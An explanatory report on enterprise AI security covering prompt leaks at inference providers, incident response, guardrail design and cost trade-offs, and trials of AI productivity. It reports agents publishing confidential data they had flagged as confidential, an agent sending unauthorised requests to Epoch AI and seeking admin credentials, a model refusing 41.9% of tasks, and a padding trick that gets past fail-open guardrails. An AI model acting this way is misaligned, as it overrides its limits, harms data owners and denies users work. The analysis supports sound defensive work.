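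Constantin (2026) describes three breaches at hosting providers in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, the earliest dating from mid-July. In the largest, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, searched for more credentials and attempted to create their own users. The planted keys appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS.

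Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, Zero Data Retention (ZDR) could not have protected these requests. Under that setting, a provider should not routinely store prompts, but the attacker had a copy before the provider decided whether to store anything. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had ZDR enabled.

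Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, which sends each request to the cheapest seller of a model, some sellers logged customers' prompts and tried to use the secrets in them. A person on a home connection in France tried by hand to log in to Dragos's servers with passwords from two prompts.

The systems of a Chinese AI lab opened the planted links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the prompts marked ZDR or "no data collection". The original report did not name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, states that Dragos identified it as MiniMax. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in logs and opened some automatically.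 In the requests it checked, MiniMax found no sign that prompts or replies had reached outsiders.

In one case, people certainly saw a planted link. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after the prompt, and that six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Outside the prompt, Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so the rest must have come from a stored copy. KBY Technologies concludes that this was a copy of the full prompt. However, the link could also have come from a security log of links, and whoever posted it may have been investigating Dragos's complaint.

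The experiment's strongest evidence is the use of AWS keys that existed in only one prompt. Somebody must have read that prompt or a copy of it and then tried to log in. An opened link is weaker evidence, since an automated security check may have opened it. Some tools that scan for secrets also test whether a key works, so the company should look at what was done with the key next, such as creating new users, which is hard to explain as a test.

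Dragos considers it almost certain that real customers' prompts were stolen, because the breached providers handled real requests alongside the planted ones, but it did not observe this directly. The experiment also doesn't show how likely an ordinary prompt is to leak, since Dragos chose where to send its prompts and the thefts were concentrated at particular providers and times. A planted secret that nobody uses doesn't prove that a provider is safe, because a thief who wants contracts may never try the planted passwords.

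OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many inference providers, announced its response to the findings on November 22 in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (the entry points that providers offer for particular models) and notified all potentially affected customers. The testing showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter is adapting the method to run such checks continuously.

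OpenRouter also links to incident notices from Phala, Novita and Together AI, whose leak through a coding agent came up earlier. Cornelißen reports that an attacker took over one of Phala's servers and could read requests to one model between October 21 and November 8. Novita mistakenly sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has said whether the three breached providers are the three that OpenRouter removed.

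The invented firm could run a small version of this test by sending each supplier made-up prompts that contain fake keys. It would use a different key each time so that it could trace an alarm to a supplier and date. Suppose an attacker copies 2% of a supplier's traffic and tries half the keys in it. Each planted key then has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, so 100 keys give a 63% chance of detection and 300 give 95%. The firm should spread the keys over weeks, because the largest theft Dragos found happened in short periods.

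The firm could plant decoy keys in its trace store and in the folders where coding agents work, as well as in the accounts folder. An alarm from an agent's folder needs more careful checking, since an agent that finds a key may try it while doing its job.

### What to do after an alarm

Suppose the browser software at the example firm reports that a salesperson has pasted 300 customers' details and a database password into a personal chatbot account. Jungco (2026), in *Public AI App Data Exposure*, advises companies to verify the exposure, preserve evidence, contain the risk and assess their duty to notify. That order makes sense for documents, but if the password still works, the firm should change it before investigating.

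hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, shows how little time there may be. The author, a security researcher, planted fake AWS keys on decoy servers. Over six days, one operator stole 53 of them and tried to use them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. No security team can read an alert that quickly. The firm should let software revoke a key automatically if replacing it would do little harm, and have a person on call for the rest.

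To confirm a leak, someone reads the flagged text and checks whether the customers and the password in it are real, and whether the browser blocked the prompt or only recorded it. This takes a few minutes. If the alarm came from a canary token, they check whether a colleague, an agent or a security tool could have used it.

To preserve evidence, the team saves the browser record, the database's access log and any vendor transcript before they are automatically deleted. It asks the salesperson to export the conversation and not to delete it yet. If the leak happened at a supplier, the firm should quickly ask for the supplier's access records. MiniMax deleted the links it had collected from its security logs, which protects customers but could leave them with less to investigate.

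The firm replaces the password and checks every login since the salesperson pasted it. It also has to look for credentials missing from the alert. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, told affected customers to search their prompts and the model's outputs for keys, passwords and private links, and to revoke whatever had leaked. Private links are easy to forget, but anyone who has one may be able to open the document behind it.

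If the salesperson used a business account, the firm can ask the provider to delete the conversation, confirm the deletion in writing, and state whether copies remain in backups or with other companies. If it was a personal account, the salesperson has to delete the conversation. Either way, the firm still needs a new password.

The 300 customers' details are personal data, so the firm may have to tell the regulator about the breach within 72 hours under European law. It does not have to if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, but it must also tell the customers if the risk is high. Contracts with customers or insurers may set shorter deadlines. The legal department should therefore hear about the alarm on the first day, even if the security team does not yet know whether anyone has read the data.

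## How are guardrails designed, and how well do they work?

In an LLM application, a company can place guardrails on the employee's input, the content the application retrieves, tool calls, and the model's reply. In published tests, the best checkers blocked most unwanted requests within about a tenth of a second and wrongly blocked few harmless ones, but mainly after someone had adapted them to a narrow task. If an action could do serious damage, it is safer to remove the agent's ability to take it than to rely on a checker or the model itself to detect the danger.

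### Where a check can sit

Suppose a salesperson at the invented firm asks an agent to draft a renewal offer and email it to the customer.

An input check scans the user's request before it reaches the model. It can block a pasted password or a request the agent was never meant to handle, but it can't check what retrieval later adds to the prompt.

A check on retrieved content examines documents and web pages before they enter the prompt. It can exclude files labelled Confidential and look for hidden instructions, which usually arrive in this material rather than in what the employee types. It also processes the most text, since the application may add several thousand words to an employee's two-line request.

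A guardrail can check an agent's tool call before it runs, including the recipient and the attachment. This is often the most useful place to check an agent, because the software can compare exact values, such as the recipient's address, without working out why the model chose them.

An output check scans the reply before the salesperson sees it, and could catch another customer's discount terms. The software has to hold the reply back until the check finishes, so it can't show the reply word by word unless it checks the text in pieces. The check also comes too late to stop actions, because the agent may already have sent the email.

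Many guardrails cover only some of these points. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. The system checks the customer's request and the agent's final response, but not the tool calls in between. Uber plans to add checks on those calls.

### What happens after a check finds something

The software can allow the request, redact part of it, warn the employee, ask a person to decide, or block it.

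Redaction replaces the confidential part of a prompt and passes on the rest. The software might swap a card number for a placeholder, let the model draft a letter, and then put the number back. This works for identifiers, but not for a sentence like "We close the Lyon office in March", because removing the confidential information also removes what the user is asking about.

A warning shows the employee what the check found and lets her decide whether to proceed. It suits checks with uncertain results, since she usually knows whether the text is already public. A warning doesn't help when an agent runs overnight and nobody is there to read it.

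Asking a person for approval is slower. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) describes an email-handling system at the software company EPAM in which a task may wait hours or days for approval, so the system has to save its state and resume later. The paper also discusses whether software could wrongly reuse an approval. The firm can prevent this by tying each approval to the exact text and recipient, and asking again if either changes. It should also keep approval requests rare, because someone who gets fifty a day will probably stop reading them.

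A block should come with a reason and a permitted alternative. Otherwise the employee may simply try again on her own phone.

### Fixed rules, small classifiers and language models

A fixed rule usually runs in less than a millisecond and costs almost nothing. It is reliable when the question has an exact answer, such as whether an address is on a list, but does badly when the answer depends on meaning.

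Grynets and colleagues tested a pattern-based guard on 29 labelled cases and report a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688. The guard caught 11 of 16 bad cases and flagged 4 of 13 harmless ones. The team built many of the cases to slip past the patterns, and cautions that the results are not production rates. The sample is also so small that catching one more bad case would have raised recall by six percentage points. More than half the test cases were bad, but bad cases are rare in real traffic, so precision there would be far lower.

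A small classifier may flag harmless questions because they contain alarming words. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) tested this with Chinese legal and compliance questions, such as whether posting radical slogans on a foreign website is a crime. Before tuning, a model with 322 million parameters wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions (35.71%). After training on similar questions, it flagged one (0.42%), though with a sample of this size the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%.

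The tuning lowered the model's accuracy on a broader set of safety questions from 60.33% to 56.81%, and Chen had to mix general examples back into the training to recover it. At the invented firm, an untuned checker might well block lawyers asking about fraud and HR staff asking about harassment, so the firm should test it on those departments' prompts first.

A company should also test its guardrails in every language its staff use. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) trained an existing guard model on prompts from Taiwan, where a common word for "daughter-in-law" often means "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions. The trained model's false positive rate was 94.9% lower than the best competing model's (about 0.2% versus 3.9%). The test covered harmful content, not company secrets, but a detector of confidential text could have the same trouble with local usage.

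A large language model used as a judge needs no training examples, but writing out its reasoning takes time. Chen puts the delay of many guard models that generate text at 200 to 600 milliseconds, compared with about 35 to 50 for models that give a verdict in one pass. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) reduces the delay by having the model give its verdict first and its explanation afterwards. For text, the median verdict took 65 milliseconds and the full response 653, so the software can act on the verdict while the explanation goes to the log.

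The same test suggests that a small tuned model can match a much larger judge. On privacy violations in text, Protect had an F1 score of 74.7%, compared with 66.1% for GPT-4.1. On prompt injection, the scores were 96.6% and 79.6%. But Avinash and colleagues work for FutureAGI, which developed Protect, and they trained it on data from the same sources as the test. The privacy test had only 121 violations, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model. The low privacy scores are still informative because privacy was one of the hardest categories for every model tested and is the closest to leak detection.

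| Type of check | Best suited to | Typical delay | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rule | Recipients, file labels, permissions, formats | Under 1 ms | Keeping the rules current |
| Small classifier | One well-defined category with many examples | 20–100 ms | Labelled examples and retraining |
| Language model as judge | Written policies and unusual cases | 200 ms to over a second | Fees or hardware for each check |

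Running costs are small compared with the cost of mistakes. If a judge costs $1 per million tokens, checking the firm's 100,000 daily prompts at 4,000 tokens each costs $400 a day. If it wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless prompts, and each block wastes $2 of an employee's time, the mistakes cost about $2,000 a day.

Some leak detectors first run a check that needs little computing power, but this doesn't always save time. In a live test by Chen, the first check settled 123 of 130 questions and passed the other seven to a larger model. The two-stage system took 41.63 milliseconds on average, while the larger model alone, running on a specialized chip, took 21.77 milliseconds. The two-stage design saves capacity on expensive hardware, but a company that wants speed should measure both designs before choosing.

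### What Uber gave up for speed

Uber wanted at least 90% of its guardrail's checks to finish in under 100 milliseconds. Models accessed through OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs could not meet this target consistently because of network and serving delays, so Uber compared five models on its own servers. Each model read a description of the agent's purpose and answered only "allow" or "block".

| Model | Harmless requests approved | Generic attacks approved | Out-of-scope requests approved | Median delay |
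| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 11% | 5% | 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 12% | 0.5% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 7% | 0% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 15% | 5% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 7% | 1% | 150 ms |

The smallest model approved only 18% of what Pal and colleagues call targeted adversarial requests, but it also blocked between a third and half of the harmless requests. Some of its success against attacks therefore came from blocking many requests of every kind, which a buyer who saw only the attack results would miss.

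Of the five models, the one Uber chose approved the largest share of generic attacks, 15%. Uber accepted this because the model was fast and wrongly blocked very few customers. The median time of 95 milliseconds doesn't show whether nine in ten checks met the target, but in a separate load test on one accelerator chip, 90% of checks finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds, excluding network time. That speed depends partly on Uber's short requests. About 93% of the text in each check is a standard preamble that the system processes once and reuses. An internal assistant that adds long documents to its prompts would give the checker much more new text to process.

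Uber also tested how best to describe what an agent may do, using 2,076 mostly synthetic messages for four imaginary agents. These results leave out messages that mix permitted and forbidden requests:

| Instructions to the checker | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| List of forbidden requests | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
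| List of permitted requests, revised once | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Both lists | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A list of permitted requests worked much better than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can list everything that an agent is not for. The test somewhat favours this approach because Uber based the correct answers on the same list it gave the checker. The approach also needs an agent with a narrow purpose. The invented firm could write such a list for its renewal agent, but could hardly write one for a general chat assistant that staff use for everything from translation to tax questions.

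Pal and colleagues report that, in production, the system wrongly blocks under 1% of harmless interactions and wrongly allows under 2% of those it should block. These rates are for customers writing directly to the agent. The tests don't cover instructions hidden in retrieved documents or attacks spread over several turns.

### How sure should a check be before it blocks?

Most classifiers and some judges produce a probability, and the company has to choose the level at which to block. Suppose the probability that a prompt violates the policy is *p*. If the firm allows the prompt, its expected loss is *p* × C_leak, where C_leak is the cost of a leak. If it blocks the prompt, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × C_block, where C_block is the cost of stopping harmless work. Blocking is cheaper when

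*p* × C_leak > (1 − *p*) × C_block,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_block / (C_block + C_leak).

If a wrong block costs $2 and a leak costs $500, the threshold for blocking a prompt is a 2/502 chance of a violation, or about 0.4%. The threshold is this low because a leak costs as much as 250 wrong blocks. At this threshold, the firm blocks about 250 harmless prompts for every violation it stops.

Human review adds a third option besides allowing or blocking a prompt. If a review costs $1 and the reviewer is always right, allowing the prompt costs less than reviewing it when *p* is below 0.2%, and blocking it costs less than reviewing it when *p* is above 50%. Prompts between those thresholds should go to the reviewer. Real reviewers make mistakes and cause delays, so the range would be narrower in practice.

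The formula also assumes that the probabilities are accurate, which is hard to achieve at such low values. After tuning, the stated confidence of the model Chen tested differed from its accuracy by an average of about 1.1 percentage points, nearly three times the 0.4% threshold. The firm could check its own detector by labelling prompts that scored near the threshold, but 1,000 of them would contain only about four violations. It might do better to try several thresholds on labelled prompts and compare the total cost of the mistakes at each.

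The same costs can help the firm choose between models. Suppose 100 of its 100,000 daily prompts are attacks, and both models perform as they did in Uber's tests. On a random sample of harmless requests, the model Uber chose approved 99% and the slower Qwen3-VL-30B approved 96%. The slower model would therefore block about 3,000 more harmless prompts a day, costing $6,000, and stop eight more attacks, saving $4,000. Uber's choice is better at these costs. If a successful attack cost $1,000, the slower model would be better.

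### Several checks in a row

Companies often add checks one at a time, each with a small error rate. If five independent checks each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, together they block about 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵). At the invented firm, that is about 4,900 harmless prompts a day, or more than two per employee.

Real checks are rarely independent. If all five wrongly flag the same unusual prompts, the combined false-positive rate stays close to 1%. But checks that similar probably also miss the same violations, so the extra four add little protection. The firm should measure the combined rate on its own traffic.

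False blocks and delays add up when an agent takes many steps to complete a task. If a firm checks each of ten tool calls and wrongly blocks 1% of them, about 9.6% of harmless tasks hit at least one block. Ten checks of 95 milliseconds each add almost a second, which matters little for a task that takes minutes but would annoy someone waiting for a chat reply.

### Can a company rely on the model's own discretion?

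A company could skip some of these checks if models reliably avoided disclosing confidential material. In November 2026, the security vendor Cyberhaven tested whether they do. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), Cyberhaven's researchers built a simulated marketing workflow and asked agents to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could read internal documents, including customer data and board papers marked confidential.

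商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a test of five models (DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi K3, Qwen and GPT-6.1) in which confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs. Three open-weight models disclosed information in 57 of their 60 runs, and in 16 of those they made entire confidential files public. The other two models therefore disclosed information in 30 of their 40 runs.

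The agents often noted during the task that the material was confidential but published it anyway. 商傳媒 adds that the prompts explicitly asked for confidentiality. If so, repeating the request more firmly is unlikely to be enough to prevent leaks.

Asking the user did not help much either. In 69 of the 87 runs, the agent never raised the disclosed material with the simulated user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied. When an agent asked for permission, the user told it to use its judgment. This is a harsh test because a real manager might have said no, though some busy managers do answer like that.

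Cyberhaven tested one task in one simulated company, and chose a task where confidential figures were relevant to the report, so the 87% does not estimate how often agents leak in ordinary work. An automated system classified the results. People who reviewed 29 runs confirmed that information had become public in all of them and agreed with the exact classification in 26. Cyberhaven benefits from an alarming result. It did not include its own product for agents in the test, so the experiment does not measure how much a guardrail would have helped.

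It does show that a company can't rely on a model's discretion as its main control over publishing. The approval step has to be outside the model, in the publishing tool, so that the agent can't publish until someone has seen the finished text. The reviewer should see the full text, not the agent's summary, which may leave out the confidential part. Blocking uploads of labelled files wouldn't be enough, since many disclosures consisted of facts the agent had copied into a new report.

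The firm could also give the agent a folder of only releasable figures. An agent that analyzes the board papers for the directors needs to read them but doesn't need to publish anything.

A low leak rate can also be misleading if a model leaks little because it refuses tasks. In a benchmark by UKP Lab, a German research group, GPT-5.4 leaked relatively little, but mainly because it refused 41.9% of the time. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did useful work while leaking little. A company comparing models should count completed tasks as well as leaks.

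### Limits that remove a capability

A classifier or judge estimates whether an action is acceptable, so it will sometimes be wrong, whereas a limit on the agent's tools or access makes the action impossible. For example, the firm can give the renewal agent a read-only database account, or an email tool that sends only to the address in the customer's record. With that email tool, the agent can't email the contract to any other address, even if it tries to follow a hidden instruction.

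This difference matters most under attack, because detectors do worse against people who deliberately try to get past them than against ordinary mistakes.

Limits also help when nobody is attacking. 商傳媒 describes a test at the US startup Trajectory Labs in which an agent running on Gemini 4 Argon looked for the answer to a mathematical problem that did not exist. Within three hours, it sent more than 36,000 requests to the systems of the research group Epoch AI without permission, and tried to obtain administrators' credentials and impersonate staff. Trajectory Labs then announced that all future experiments would run in fully isolated environments with an emergency stop. If the test environment had blocked outside connections from the start, the requests would not have reached Epoch AI, and no detector would have been needed to judge which ones were suspicious.

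Companies can also limit which tools an agent can use. The same article reports that the security company OX Security examined more than 540,000 software packages and add-ons. Of the MCP servers that its system had flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injections or malicious tool code. That figure covers only flagged servers, but it is still a good reason to let agents connect only to servers that someone at the company has reviewed. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode similarly restricts ChatGPT's contact with outside systems.

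Grynets and colleagues recommend letting the model propose an action or draft a message, but using fixed rules to decide whether it has the authority to go ahead. This limits the damage a bad draft can do, though it doesn't prevent one.

Limits also have drawbacks. An email tool restricted to existing customers can't be used to contact a new prospect, and staff who find an agent too restricted may turn to an unapproved one. The wrong content can also go through a permitted channel, such as one customer's discount terms in an email to another, so the firm still needs detectors to check what its limits let through.

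### When the check itself fails

A check can crash, time out or receive a prompt that is too long for it. The company has to decide in advance whether to then let requests through unchecked (failing open) or block them (failing closed).

The cost formula can also help decide whether a check should fail open or closed. Suppose the invented firm's prompt scanner is down for one hour of an eight-hour day. About 12,500 prompts arrive in that hour, and if one in a thousand contains confidential data, 12 or 13 of them do. Blocking everything would cost about $25,000, while letting everything through would cost about $6,250 even if every one of those 12 or 13 prompts led to a $500 leak. For ordinary chat, the scanner should therefore fail open. For a tool that can email the whole customer database, the check should fail closed, because a single leak could cost far more than an hour's delay.

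Failing open is also riskier if an outsider can cause the failure. Uber's guardrail rejects prompts over its length limit, which make up 2.1% of production traffic, before the model reads them. Letting these requests through unchecked would allow an attacker to bypass the guardrail by adding filler, but blocking them may stop more harmless requests than the classifier's mistakes do.

A shared gateway concentrates this risk. Grynets and colleagues point out that an outage, an exhausted quota or a changed response format at the gateway can affect several components at once. They also want software to distinguish an empty result from an unavailable service, so the firm's logs should record "found nothing" and "did not run" separately.

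Fixed rules can fail silently too, as Microsoft's did in the Copilot Chat fault.

### Trial runs and planted cases

Before a company lets a new check block requests, it can run the check on live traffic and only record what it would have done, which Pal and colleagues call shadow mode. At Uber, a new version first has to pass tests on three sets of examples: clear-cut cases, attacks and real traffic. A person then reviews the new version, and it runs in shadow mode. Next, it handles blocking for a limited share of requests before it takes over completely. If results get worse, Uber goes back to the previous version.

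A trial run shows how often the old and new versions of a guardrail disagree, but not which one is right. Someone has to read a sample of the disagreements, plus some cases where the two agree, since both can be wrong. At Uber, a stronger model first assesses the cases without access to the guardrail's decision, and reviewers then settle the disputed ones.

A trial run also can't show how people react to being blocked. Staff may reword their prompts, complain or move to a personal account. The firm could therefore begin blocking in one department and watch whether use of the approved assistant drops.

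After launch, the firm needs planted test cases, like the dummy "Project Bunny" email that could have revealed the Copilot fault. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, from the country's AI safety institute, groups agents' mistakes in a way that suggests what to plant:

- For data that is sensitive in itself, the firm could put an invented password in a file that the agent has to summarize.
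- For data that is sensitive because of who receives it, it could put internal notes next to a draft email to a customer.
- For data that only a company policy makes sensitive, it could use an unlabelled document from a project that its rules exclude from AI tools.

The firm should add harmless cases that resemble these, such as a long order number or a lawyer's question about fraud, and write some of them in French for the Lyon office. Without harmless cases, a check that blocked everything would get a perfect score. The firm should also keep the test cases separate from the examples it uses to improve the check, as Uber does.

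The test should check the final outcome of each case. If the agent tries to email the invented password to an outside mailbox that the firm controls, the tester should look in that mailbox, because a "blocked" log entry doesn't prove that the email never left the firm.

Sixty cases a month are enough to reveal that a check has stopped working, but not to prove that it is very good. A check that catches all 60 could still miss up to about 5% of similar cases. The firm should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the checker or the agent's tools, because any of these changes can alter the results without causing an error message.

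## How can a company tell whether its AI tools help?

A company can test whether an AI tool helps by giving it to some randomly chosen teams before others and timing the same work in both groups. It can then weigh any time saved against all the money and staff time the tool requires. Log-ins and token counts are easier to collect, but they measure only how much staff use the tool. Users can also badly misjudge how much time they save. In one well-known experiment, software developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

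### Five levels of measurement

The logs described earlier supply the figures for activity and cost. For the other three levels, someone has to judge replies, time tasks or compare sales.

| Level | Example at the invented firm | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity | 1,600 of 2,000 staff used the assistant this month | Staff have access and try it | Whether it helped them |
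| Cost | Each renewal offer uses $0.50 of tokens | What the firm pays | What it gets for the money |
| Quality of output | 90% of drafts state the customer's terms correctly | Whether the drafts are fit to use | Whether staff would have done as well alone |
| Time per task | An offer takes 50 minutes with the tool and 57 without | The time saved on that task, if the comparison is fair | What staff do with the saved time |
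| Business results | The share of customers who renew | Whether the firm is better off, if the comparison is fair | Which part of the work improved |

Business results matter most, but they depend on so many other things that a small improvement is hard to detect. If 80% of the firm's customers normally renew, a trial would need about 6,400 customers in each group to detect a rise to 82% reliably. Most companies will therefore have to rely on time and quality, and they should measure both on the same tasks, because writing an offer ten minutes faster doesn't help if it promises the wrong discount.

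### Why usage is a poor target

Definitions of use are often loose. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which reports on a trial across the UK government, counted people as active users if they had interacted with Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days. About 80% of licence holders met that standard, but the figure includes anyone who tried Copilot once in that period and then stopped.

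Token counts can rise because a tool works badly. An employee who rewrites a prompt four times before getting a usable answer uses more tokens than one who succeeds the first time. An agent that repeats a failing step also uses extra tokens.

These measures become less reliable when managers reward employees for high scores. An employee who wants to move up a ranking can have an agent summarize the same long contract every morning. The VibecodedThis blog post *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* reports that Amazon shut down an internal token leaderboard after employees gamed it. It also reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, which shows heavy use but not whether the money was wasted.

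Usage figures can help a firm spot unused licences. If a department has paid for 200 licences and only 30 people have logged in, the firm can save money or find out what is stopping the others. But it shouldn't make usage a goal.

### Scoring quality with another model

A program can check some parts of a reply exactly, such as whether the discount in an offer matches the customer database. Other checks, such as whether a summary leaves out an important clause, take judgment, and companies often use a language model for these. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) puts the cost of using a model at $10 to $50 per thousand replies, compared with more than $1,000 for people. It also cites earlier studies in which the model's ratings typically had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.85 with human labels, though this varies a lot by task.

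The firm should therefore compare the model judge's ratings with people's ratings of the firm's own work. It could ask two experienced salespeople to label the same 200 replies as good or bad without seeing each other's answers, then settle their disagreements. If they disagree often, the criteria are probably too vague for a model as well.

Suppose the salespeople agree that 160 replies are good and 40 are bad. The judge catches 30 of the bad replies and wrongly fails 8 of the good ones, so it agrees with the salespeople on 91% of replies. A judge that passed every reply would still agree on 80%, so the firm should separately record the share of bad replies the judge catches (75%) and the share of good replies it wrongly fails (5%).

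It can then use those rates to correct the judge's results. If *b* is the true share of bad replies, the share that the judge fails is

0.75 × *b* + 0.05 × (1 − *b*).

If the judge fails 12% of the month's replies, *b* is 10%.

This correction works only while the judge stays the same. If the provider updates the judge's model and the new version fails 12% of good replies instead of 5%, the dashboard will show failures rising from 12% to about 18%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The firm should keep the judge on the same version where the provider allows it, and rerun the 200 labelled replies whenever the judge's model or instructions change. It should also add newly labelled replies from time to time, because staff will start asking for different things.

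A model should not be the only judge of its own replies. If it misread a clause while writing a summary, it may well misread the clause again while grading. A judge from another provider reduces this risk, although two models can still make the same mistake. When the firm compares two versions of an assistant, it should hide from the judge which version wrote each reply.

The assistant also needs regular tests. Commey tried adding generic rules to the prompts of two small models. In the worst case, the number of correct, properly cited answers from retrieved documents fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Stricter instructions about the output format improved both models at another task, extracting data from text. The results show that a sensible-looking edit can do harm, but not how often, because the test cases were variations on a few handwritten ones. Commey recommends keeping 50 to 200 fixed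 cases and running them after every change.

### A staged rollout

The invented firm has 320 salespeople in 40 teams and wants to know whether its assistant speeds up renewal offers. Twenty randomly chosen teams get the assistant in January, and the other twenty get it in April. This allows a fair comparison during the first three months, and every team still gets the tool. The firm assigns whole teams because colleagues share tips and drafts, so a salesperson without the assistant might still benefit from a teammate who has it.

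Before January, an offer takes 60 minutes on average in both groups. By March it takes:

| Group | Before | March | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams with the assistant | 60 min | 50 min | −10 min |
| Teams without it | 60 min | 57 min | −3 min |

Teams with the assistant became 10 minutes faster, but teams without it also became 3 minutes faster, perhaps because the firm introduced a better template or customers asked for fewer changes that quarter. The teams with the assistant would probably have gained those 3 minutes anyway, so the assistant's effect is 7 minutes.

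The precision of the 7-minute estimate depends mostly on the number of teams. If the change in average time typically varies by about 6 minutes from team to team, 20 teams per group would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 11 minutes. With five teams per group, the interval would be about −2 to 16 minutes, so the firm couldn't rule out that the assistant had slowed people down.

The lottery matters because keen users differ from other staff. Suppose the firm had given the assistant to volunteers, who already took 55 minutes per offer while everyone else took 60. If the assistant saved each volunteer 7 minutes, comparing users with non-users would show a 12-minute difference. Volunteers may also be more willing to learn the tool, so its real effect may be larger on them than on the colleagues who get it later.

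The same problem arises if the firm drops people who never opened the assistant from the results. It should compare all the teams that got access with all the teams that didn't. If only 70% of salespeople with access used the assistant, and it had no effect on the rest, then an average effect of 7 minutes across everyone with access means an average of 10 minutes per user. The firm would use the 7-minute figure to decide whether to buy licences for everyone, and the 10-minute figure to decide whether training is worthwhile.

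The firm should time every offer from when a salesperson starts work on it, including abandoned drafts. Team averages are enough, which avoids some of the privacy problems of tracking individuals.

### Turning minutes into money

Each salesperson writes 40 renewal offers a month, and their time costs the firm $60 an hour, or $1 a minute. The trial measured time only until the first draft was ready, and the guardrails only recorded what they would have blocked, so the firm must separately subtract the costs of checking, rework and guardrails from the measured savings.

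| Item | Calculation | Per salesperson per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time saved | 40 offers × 7 minutes | +$280 |
| Licence | Fixed price | −$30 |
| Tokens | 40 offers × $0.50 | −$20 |
| Checking drafts | 40 offers × 2 extra minutes | −$80 |
| Rework | 2 bad drafts × 20 minutes | −$40 |
| Guardrail delay | 40 offers × 1 second | −$0.67 |
| False blocks | 1% of 200 prompts × $2 | −$4 |
| **Net** | | **about +$105** |

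If the firm had ignored the comparison group and used 10 minutes as the saving per offer, it would have calculated a net gain of about $225 a month. Costs are about $175 a month, so the assistant has to save about 4.4 minutes per offer to break even. The confidence interval of 3 to 11 minutes therefore covers results from a loss of about $55 a month to a gain of about $265. The firm might extend the trial before signing a long contract.

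Rework is easy to miss because someone other than the AI tool's user often does it. Fortune (2025) describes research by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab on "workslop", low-effort AI output that takes time to clean up. A salesperson can save time by sending the legal department a careless draft that a lawyer then has to fix. The firm should therefore time the whole process, from the customer's request to the approved offer.

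In this example the delay from guardrails hardly matters, but false blocks could. If 10% of prompts were falsely blocked, this would cost $40 a month, more than the licence, and some salespeople might stop using the assistant. The calculation should also include the losses that guardrails prevent. If one prompt in a thousand contains confidential data and the guardrail catches 90% of these, it stops 0.18 such prompts per salesperson per month. If each would have led to a $500 leak, the guardrail saves $90. Its delays and false blocks cost $4.67, so it saves more than it costs if at least one in nineteen of the prompts it stops would have led to such a leak.

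All of this assumes that an hour saved is worth an hour's pay. That is true only if salespeople use the time for something valuable, such as calling more customers.

### Experiments with software developers

METR, a research organization that studies AI capabilities, ran the best-known experiment on time per task. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. A later update, METR (2026), reports that from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had sped them up, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

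METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first study, tasks now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Bowley objects to posts that present the 18% figure as a productivity boost. It covers only ten people, and METR considers the data too unreliable to measure the effect.

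METR's later study had a selection problem. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so METR lost some of the people who expected the most from it. The pay was also lower than the $150 an hour offered in the first study. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Participants who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

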